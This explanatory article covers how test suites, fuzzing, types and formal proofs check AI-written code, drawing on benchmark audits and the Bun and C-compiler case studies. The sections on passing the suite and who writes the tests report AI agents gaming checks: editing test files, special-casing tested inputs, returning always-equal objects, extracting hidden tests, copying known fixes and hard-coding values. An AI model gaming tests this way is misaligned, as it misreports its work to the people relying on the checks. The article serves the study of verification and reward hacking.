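# Test suites, fuzzing, types and formal specifications as checks on AI-written software

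## What a check on a program establishes

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what people want. Programmers do part of this through code review, in which a colleague reads each change line by line before it joins the shared code. They leave the rest to checks, or verifiers, which are automatic procedures that accept or reject a program. Four kinds are in wide use. An example test runs the program on an input that a programmer picked and compares the output with an answer worked out beforehand. Fuzzing runs the program on very many generated inputs and checks for crashes or broken rules. A type system examines the program's text without running it and rejects code that mixes up kinds of data, such as numbers and names. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, which a machine checks step by step, that the program meets a written statement of what it must do.

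AI systems now write code faster than people can read it, so people rely more on these automatic checks to decide whether to trust software. How much trust a check deserves depends on what it means for a program to pass, which varies greatly between kinds of check.

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, in a form that a machine can check. Ordinary language is rarely that precise. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. A typical language model writes code for the first reading, so a user who meant the second gets the wrong program. Lahiri specifies the second reading with two machine-checkable conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly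 once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These conditions still don't fix the order of the result or how many copies of each number it contains, so they accept both [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4].

### One function under four checks

Every check has three parts: the property it tests, the inputs it tests that property on, and the assumptions needed to rely on the result. A function that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order is simple enough to illustrate all three.

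| Check | Property | Inputs covered | Assumptions | A bad function that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | `sort([3,1,2])` returns `[1,2,3]` | One list | The expected answer is right; other lists behave alike | One that returns `[1,2,3]` whatever the input |
| Fuzzing run | No crash, no endless loop | The generated lists, perhaps millions | Any fault shows up as a crash or a hang; the generator reaches the lists that matter | One that returns its input unchanged |
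| Type: list of integers in, list of integers out | Any result is a list of integers | All lists of integers | The type checker and the compiler work correctly | One that always returns the empty list |
| Full functional specification, with a proof | The output is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the input | All lists of integers | The specification is what the user wanted; the proof checker, compiler and hardware work correctly | None with a wrong result, but a hopelessly slow one passes |

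A full functional specification fixes the correct result for every permitted input. The one in the table, for sorting an input list a into an output list b of length n, has two clauses: b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and every value x occurs in b exactly as often as in a. Programmers who write such specifications for the first time tend to forget the second clause. Without it, a program could return the empty list for every input and still meet the specification. Together, the clauses allow only one output for a list of numbers, because the smallest number has to come first, the next smallest second, and so on. If the function sorts people by age, two people of the same age can stand in either order, so the specification needs a rule for ties before it fixes the result.

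Checks differ in two separate ways: how many inputs they cover and how much they establish about the result. The type covers every list but establishes very little about the result, while the example test establishes the exact result for a single list. Saying only that software "passed its checks" leaves out both the inputs covered and the property established.

Assumptions can also substitute for coverage. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit integers, and a machine that tested a million of them every second would get through about 3 × 10¹³ in a year. But if the function only compares elements with one another and does not otherwise use their values, only their relative order matters. Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a laptop can test them all. If the assumption holds, this test run is exhaustive for lists of ten different numbers. A function with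 a special case for the number 4,096 would violate this assumption, and the run might never include that number.

A test oracle is whatever determines whether the output of a test run is right. In the example test, the oracle is the answer that the programmer wrote down. In the fuzzing run, it is only the operating system's report of a crash, so a function that sorts nothing passes. A tester can supply a better oracle, such as a trusted older sorting program or the two clauses of the specification, evaluated on each output. Using the clauses turns the fuzzing run into a property-based test, which checks the same property as the proof, but only on the lists that the generator produces. Programmers can also leave such a check in the finished program, where it runs on every input from real users. As Lahiri points out, this catches an error only when something triggers it, and it slows the program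 down.

### Rice's theorem, and why proofs are possible anyway

No check can correctly determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. A property is behavioural if it concerns what a program does when it runs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Whether a program's text contains an if-statement is not a behavioural property, and a simple search can determine it.

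The argument is short. Suppose someone had a procedure that decided, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program that first runs P on x, throws away the result, and then sorts its list by a method known to be right. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P comes to a stop on x. So the supposed procedure would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. With small changes the construction works for every other non-trivial behavioural property. (Real computers have finite memory, which puts them outside the letter of the theorem, but the number of states to go through is so large that this is of no practical help.)

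The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a function can sort a list of numbers by taking them one at a time and inserting each into its proper place in the output. The output starts empty, and an empty list is in order. Each insertion keeps the output in order and adds exactly that number. The input runs out after finitely many steps, so the function finishes with all the input numbers in order. This argument covers lists of every length, and a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs and have them mechanically checked, can confirm a formal version of it.

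Because of Rice's theorem, practical tools have to compromise. Some reject correct programs because they cannot establish that the programs are correct. Others accept some faulty programs. A third option is to require the author to supply a proof with the program. Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but checking one is routine because it only involves confirming that each step follows from the rules. An owner who requires proofs will reject some correct programs that nobody managed to prove correct, which may be acceptable if new programs are easy to produce.

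Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, describes a recent case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had an AI agent convert the widely used compression library zlib into Lean with minimal human guidance. The agent proved that compressing any data shorter than 1,024³ bytes and then decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level. The size limit comes from the way the agent built the proof. The property doesn't require the program to make data smaller, because a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The new version also passed the library's existing tests, which de Moura cites as evidence that it behaves like the old one, though a finite set of tests can't establish this.

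### What changes when an AI system is the author

The logic so far applies no matter who wrote the program, but AI authorship changes the circumstances in which people use checks. The most visible change is the volume of AI-written code. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that 75 percent of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026. The share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

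The share is higher at Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) attributes to Claude more than 80 percent of the lines the company merged into its production code in May. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for a planned sale of shares, gives a figure of more than 90 percent of "contributions" for September. The prospectus also reports that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of the company's own use of Claude, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold over the first nine months of 2026.

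Both companies reported these figures about themselves, and both sell AI coding tools. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and that no outside party has verified the internal metrics. In June, Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality and almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. The rise from 8 to 45 within months may be partly due to a change in what the company counted.

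The share was lower outside the AI companies, though that may have changed. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions that US authors put on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. That estimate is already old for this field. GitHub received roughly one billion commits, or recorded changes, in 2025, and Anthropic notes that it was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

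Human review has not kept up with the volume of code. If a colleague spent half an hour a day in 2024 reviewing one engineer's changes, reviewing 45 times as much code with the same care would take more than 22 hours a day. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck in its own work, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website claude.ai. This is useful because human engineers had let those bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. Claude wrote about 90 percent of the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the tool's developers hold that nobody keeps a complete mental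 model of the code. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Google's phrase "approved by engineers" does not specify how closely the engineers read what they approved.

Human code review was never a strong safeguard. De Moura cites Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users and went undetected through two years of code review. Still, a reviewer could notice problems that nobody had thought to test for. Lahiri adds that errors are harder to notice in AI-written code than in hand-written code, because AI-written code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests.

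The other change is in how the author uses the check. A human programmer usually writes a program and then tests it. A coding agent writes, runs the tests and revises until they pass, and developers may also have trained the underlying model on whether its code passed tests. This process selects for programs that pass, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one faulty program in a hundred, and a task is so hard that every attempt is faulty. A single attempt has a 1 percent chance of being accepted. If the agent can make 200 independent attempts and stop when one passes, the chance that a faulty program is accepted is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The check is the same in both cases, but passing it is much weaker evidence of correctness in the second, even if nobody intends to deceive.

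De Moura sees this in a C compiler (a program that translates the language C into machine instructions) that Anthropic had parallel AI agents write in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux operating system, but by his account it hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and will not generalise. He concludes that a sufficiently adversarial author can overfit any fixed testing strategy, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed". He is right about testing, because a finite set of tests doesn't constrain what a program does on other inputs. His claim about proof needs a qualification, since the author can still exploit gaps in the specification. If the sorting specification lacks its second clause, an agent under pressure to produce a proof has an incentive to write a program that always returns the empty list, and it can validly prove that this program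 meets the specification.

### Code beyond human judgement

Anthropic uses the word "superhuman" for a related result. It gives each new model the same exercise, which is to take code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company cautions against reading the 52 as a speed-up for real training runs. "Superhuman" here describes performance at the task, and code that runs very fast may still be easy to read.

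From here on, "superhuman code" means AI-written code that is too long or too difficult for qualified people to judge by reading. A million lines of clear code qualify if no team has time to read them, and so does a single page of heavily optimised code that no available expert can follow. The definition depends on the readers as well as the code, so a program can become superhuman when the people who understood it leave.

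An owner who can no longer read such code still needs to know which properties no check certifies and what work is left to people. Correct sorting is easy to state as a rule about inputs and outputs, but security against an unanticipated attacker, the absence of a hidden backdoor, and how easily someone can change the program five years later are much harder to state this way. De Moura expects specification to become the core of engineering and thinks it is easier than writing an optimised program. Lahiri is more worried about specification, because only the user can say whether it is right, even if a machine can check the program against it.

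## Test suites written as examples

The most common kind of example test is the unit test, which covers one small part of a program, usually a single function. For example, a function `common` should return the numbers two lists share, in ascending order and without repeats. A programmer picks an input, such as the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], and works out by hand that the answer is [2, 3]. The test calls the function on that input and passes only if it returns [2, 3]. A test suite is a collection of such tests, and a program passes the suite if it passes every test.

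A suite is a list of input-output pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and a program P passes exactly when P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. P can do anything with other inputs. For example, a lookup table that stores the n expected answers and returns an empty list for everything else will pass. Even among functions from one byte to one byte, of which there are 256²⁵⁶, a suite of ten tests on different inputs accepts 256²⁴⁶.

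Tests are useful anyway because programmers rarely write lookup tables. They write general rules, and a mistake in a general rule tends to affect many inputs, often including one that somebody tested. Sometimes, though, the tests miss it. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of `common` that ChatGPT wrote. It finds the shared numbers, sorts them, and then converts them to a Python set, which removes repeats but doesn't preserve order. In the standard Python interpreter, the position of a small whole number in a small set depends on its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out in ascending order, and the function passed its original tests. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8], because 8 has remainder 0.

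### Measuring how good a suite is

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't find a fault in code that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. ChatGPT's `common` has no branches, so a single test reaches 100 percent coverage even if it misses the bug. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as a forgotten check for empty lists, because there is no line to count as uncovered.

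Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects bugs. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate bug, such as "<" changed to "≤" or a deleted statement. It runs the suite on each mutant and reports the share that fail at least one test. For example, one mutant of a correct `common` leaves out the sorting step. It would pass the tests that ChatGPT's version passed, for the same reason, showing the programmer that no test really checks the order. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which mutation testing was a much better guide to a suite's effectiveness than coverage.

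Mutation testing has its own gaps. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. For example, in a loop that finds the largest number in a list, replacing "if x > best" with "if x ≥ best" doesn't change the result. No test can detect these mutants, so a perfect score may be impossible, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can identify them all. Mutants are also variations on the existing code, so if the program and its tests share a misunderstanding of the task, the tests can detect every mutant even though the program is wrong.

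### Wrong code that passes

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to measure how much wrong code passed the tests in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. EvalPlus gave ChatGPT a correct solution to each task and prompted it for difficult inputs. EvalPlus then made many small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and ran the correct solution to get the expected answers. This raised the average to 764 tests per task. Across 26 language models, the share of tasks solved fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts a model was allowed. Two models that had ranked no better than ChatGPT on the original tests outranked it on the expanded ones.

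Those models are long out of date, but two of the findings concern the tests themselves. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong. Also, 16 tests per task, chosen for coverage, for the mutants they detected and for the wrong AI-written programs they caught, were almost as effective as the full 764, so the choice of inputs can matter more than the number.

Larger tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the code, and its change must then pass the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests, ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' changes, and examined by hand the cases where the two behaved differently. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests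 across two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. Of the changes that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 28.4 percent in Lite and 15.7 percent in Verified were wrong. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because the new tests did not reveal problems in most of it.

One of the 36 tasks required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two lists of data, x and y. The developers' test had values missing from both lists. An agent's change removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails when a value is missing from x alone, which is probably common in real data.

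Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads the test results. When a test's name and result were on different lines of the log, the program could record a line of description as the test's name. Such faults had led it to mark 64 wrong changes as passing in Lite and 79 in Verified. Together, the two causes had led SWE-bench to accept 345 wrong changes.

### Right code that fails

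A test suite can also reject correct programs. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of the 138. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, and nobody audited the other 362 in the same way.

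In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests enforced an implementation detail that was not in the task description. For example, the tests for a change to the code checker Pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that names the function differently or does without it fails every test. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what was described. One task for the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three, so an agent that fixes only the described bug fails.

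A model that passes a test like the one for `get_annotation` may have memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which version of the web framework Django introduced the required parameter. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions nearly word for word.

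OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27 percent of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34 percent). Many tests were too strict, but the engineers named tests that let incomplete work pass as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks.

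The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent. A model that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score 66 to 73 percent, so at least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3 came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests let through, and others may be lucky guesses or remembered answers.

### When passing the suite is the goal

The wrong programs so far have mostly been honest attempts, but an agent that keeps working until its tests pass can also pass them without attempting the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests of existing tasks to contradict the descriptions, which left no honest way to pass. One version changes a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 4 for the input 2 has to return 5. The other includes both the correct test and the altered one. Agents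 had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and report the problem if a test conflicted with the description. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions, which the study calls cheating.

On tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76 percent of cases with a single altered expected answer and in 54 percent with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained puzzles with one altered answer, it cheated in only 2.9 percent. Many agents edited the test file. Some left it alone and wrote code that recognised the tested input, or that counted how often the function had run so that it could give a different answer the second time. Others returned an object built to count as equal to anything, so that the test's comparison would succeed whatever the expected answer was.

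Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. In the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases under the loosest wording and 1 percent under the strictest. On SWE-bench, the equivalent change only reduced its rate from 66 to 54 percent. Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop working was more effective there. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent, though it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

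These rates do not measure how often agents cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. But OpenAI's audits show that tests that contradict the description are a real problem, and an agent that meets one in real work must also choose between following the description and passing the test.

A newer measurement comes from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. Its main figure is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it scores these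 attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every attempt that passed the tests as a success gives the highest figure, which is more than 20 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR also thinks the prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat.

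### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages JavaScript and TypeScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many such errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, notes that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a version of Claude that was not yet public.

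Bun's test suite was an unusually good check on the port. It is written in TypeScript and runs Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The tests also predate the port, so Claude could not have fitted them to its translation.

About 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 11 days, costing around $165,000 at public prices. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, so he had to change the instructions. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed memory while another component was still using it, then freed it again. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files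 had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

By 8 July users and developers had found 19 new bugs, all of which the team fixed. Sumner explains several of them:

- One line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. In Zig the whole line always ran. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from the finished product, so the file was no longer added there, although test builds worked.
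- A temporary value that Claude had left in the code reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- Bun crashed when it read a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes.
- A command for updating packages displayed the name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

All of these involve an input or setting that no test included. Nineteen bugs is few for a program of this size, but the count covers only those noticed within eight weeks. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one, and building the same project 2,000 times now takes 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745. Anthropic has used the new version inside Claude Code since June. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by searching the installed program for traces of the Rust code. Other users could then get the new version only as a preview.

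The result is good evidence that a large existing suite can guide a translation. Most new software has neither a suite like this nor an older version that defines the correct behaviour.

### The C compiler written by Claude

Anthropic's C compiler was a harder test because Claude started from scratch. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it in nearly 2,000 sessions. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He argued that they have to be nearly perfect because Claude will otherwise solve the wrong problem.

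The agents first worked on existing compiler test suites and passed about 99 percent of the tests. They then tried to compile real programs such as the database SQLite. The Linux kernel was difficult because it is effectively a single test, and a failure gives little indication of where the fault is. Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle. His software compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had probably handled its files correctly. If it failed, the software switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again, narrowing down the faulty ones. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs required a further search.

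The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but Carlini lists several defects. It uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

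De Moura's charge that the compiler hard-codes values is more serious, but *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* does not identify the values. The compiler's success with Linux, SQLite and other large programs is evidence that it doesn't rely entirely on hard-coded values, since no lookup table could compile them. But that evidence is weaker because the agents worked on several of these programs until they compiled, which made the programs part of the test suite. A fairer test would use programs that played no part in development, and Carlini acknowledges that the compiler fails on some projects. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, also reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him comparing it to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write.

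### Who writes the tests

Companies increasingly have AI systems write the tests as well as the code, which is risky when the same model writes both. Given the earlier ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list, a model that writes code to keep one copy of each number will probably also write a test that expects one copy. The test passes, and a user who wanted every repeated number dropped gets no warning. The problem is worse if the model gets the expected answer by running its own code, because the test will then pass whatever the code does.

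Suppose an author misreads one task in ten. If a second author writes the tests and misreads tasks independently, both will be wrong in only one task in a hundred, and even then their errors may not match. If the second author always makes the same mistakes as the first, the tests will catch none of the misreadings. Two AI models fall somewhere between these cases. Liu and colleagues note that different models can fail on the same tests, which is why wrong programs from one model helped them choose tests for another. Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. They couldn't simply follow its reasoning, because they weren't shown it, but they still had the same training.

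The expected answers need an independent source more than any other part of a test. EvalPlus and UTBoost used AI-generated tests successfully because the expected answers came from human-written solutions. Bun's old version and GCC served a similar purpose.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, the rate of deliberate cheating fell almost to zero. Performance on the ordinary, solvable tasks also fell, probably because tests often contain requirements that the description leaves out. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance, but methods of cheating that didn't involve editing the tests still worked.

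Hidden tests are also a weaker check if an agent can find them or the original solution. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted some of METR's hidden tests, and an agent that finds the original solution doesn't need to see the tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history. According to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, so it could evidently solve many of these tasks without looking up the fix.

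Even a secret suite loses value with repeated use, because the agent learns something about the tests from each result. The strongest arrangement is to hold some tests back until the program is finished and then run them once. If the program fails on one in every thousand typical user inputs, it has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests chosen at random from those inputs. This calculation requires someone to know the correct answer for every test, and if anyone revises the program after seeing the results, the new version needs new tests. It also covers only typical inputs, whereas an attacker would look for unusual ones.

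## Fuzzing and other tests with generated inputs

Example tests tend to leave out inputs that the programmers didn't think of. Fuzzing uses a program, called a fuzzer, to generate inputs, and it can try thousands a second. The earliest fuzzers, around 1990, fed random characters to standard Unix programs and waited for crashes. Most programs reject malformed data at once, so random characters rarely get far into them. Modern fuzzers therefore use code coverage to select which inputs to develop further.

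### The coverage-guided loop

The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, such as small image files for an image decoder. The compiler adds instructions to the decoder that record which branches each run takes. The fuzzer then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the saved inputs.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping bits, deleting a block or inserting part of another saved input.
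3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program fails, report the input.
5. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, save the input.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, which also save an input when it makes the program repeat a branch more often than before.

A fuzzer can find some crashes far faster if it saves inputs that reach new code. Suppose a program crashes only if its four-byte input is "FUZZ", and it checks the letters one at a time. A random input has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of causing the crash, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the first input that starts with F, because that input reaches the second check, and then builds on it. If each change replaces one random byte of the latest saved input with a random value, each letter takes 1,024 attempts on average (4 positions times 256 values), so the fuzzer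 finds the crash after about 4,096 attempts.

### Rare values and checksums

The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in one step, as it would with a 32-bit number. An input with three correct bytes then takes the same branch as an input with none, so the fuzzer discards it. At 1,000 runs a second, guessing the number takes about 50 days on average. A 64-bit number would take about 585 million years.

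Feedback on partial matches can restore the small steps. LibFuzzer has an optional signal called value profiles, which records how closely the two sides of a comparison agree, so the fuzzer can save an input that gets one more byte right. Other fuzzers copy the expected value straight into the input. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes white-box fuzzing, which turns the conditions along a path through the program into equations and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies them. All three methods work best when the program compares input bytes largely unchanged.

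A checksum, a number that a file's creator computes from the data and stores in the file, is harder to match. A program detects damage by computing the number again and comparing. Partial-match feedback can adjust the stored number until it fits, but the next change to the data makes it wrong again. Developers usually disable the checksum test in the version they fuzz, or recompute the checksum after every change. Neither remedy helps if the program runs some code only when the input's cryptographic hash equals a stored constant. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash, so partial matches don't help the fuzzer get closer, and solvers can't reverse the calculation. Such a condition seldom arises by accident, but someone who deliberately plants a trigger can use it.

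### Deciding whether a run failed

A generated input has no worked-out answer to go with it, so the fuzzer needs a test oracle that works for any input. Four are common, and an image decoder shows how they differ:

| Oracle | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | The decoder stops on a malformed file | It reads memory beyond the end of the image and carries on |
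| Sanitizer | The same read beyond the end of the image | It swaps red and blue in every picture |
| Stated property: saving and reloading leaves the picture unchanged | Saving loses the last row of pixels | Loading swaps red and blue, and saving swaps them back |
| Comparison with a second decoder | Either decoder swaps red and blue | Both decoders have the same fault |

A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler adds to a program to detect errors such as reading or writing outside the permitted memory. Heartbleed was an error of this kind, and it leaked data without crashing anything. Sanitizers rarely raise false alarms. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, describes sending the Firefox developers reports of 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found with help from such tools, all of which were real.

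Property-based testing developed separately from fuzzing, mostly among users of functional programming languages. Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis sells testing software, gives a simple example in Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026). If a program inserts N items into a container and then removes M of them, N − M should remain. The testing tool generates random sequences of insertions and removals and checks the rule on each. This catches wrong results as well as crashes, but only wrong results that break a rule somebody wrote down.

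The tester must also choose how to generate the inputs, and a poor choice can hide an obvious fault. Suppose a sorting function wrongly drops repeated numbers. If the generator makes lists of ten random 32-bit integers, only about one list in 95 million contains a repeat, so a run of a million lists will probably pass. If it draws the ten numbers from 0 to 9, nearly every list contains a repeat, and a test of the same property fails almost immediately.

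### Simulating a whole system

Programs that run on several computers at once are difficult to fuzz because the same input can produce different results. A message may arrive late, or the operating system may run two tasks in a different order. A developer may then be unable to reproduce a failure. Fuzzing also becomes less effective, since a slightly changed input is only useful if the program gets back to roughly the same point as before.

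Deterministic simulation testing removes this variation. At FoundationDB, a database company where Wilson used to work, the developers ran a whole network of database processes inside a single process. They replaced the real network and disks with simulated ones and wrote software that controlled the order of every task. This software could delay messages or crash a simulated computer at any moment, then replay the same events exactly.

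Wilson credits this method with letting a team of ten replace ZooKeeper, a widely used program for coordinating computers, with their own version, which he says had fewer bugs. The drawback was that FoundationDB could not depend on any outside software, because it would not have run inside the simulation. Antithesis now sells a virtual machine that makes unmodified software deterministic. Wilson has an obvious interest in praising the approach, and so does his interviewer's employer, the trading firm Jane Street, which is a customer and investor. But Jane Street had also built a simulation framework for its own use. The main assumption is that the simulated parts fail in the ways real ones do. If a real disk can lose data after confirming a save, but the simulated disk never does, the tests won't show how the database handles that loss.

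### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester runs it on n inputs chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is p ≈ 3/n.

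After 100 million such runs, the bound is 3 in 100 million, so a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to about 30 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three billion runs, or about 35 days at 1,000 runs a second. The bound is a worst case, and the program may well have no faults. *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme's statistical framework for fuzzing, suggests using Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next input fails. The rule gives 1/(n + 2), or about ten failures a day here, but it assumes that all failure rates are equally likely before testing begins.

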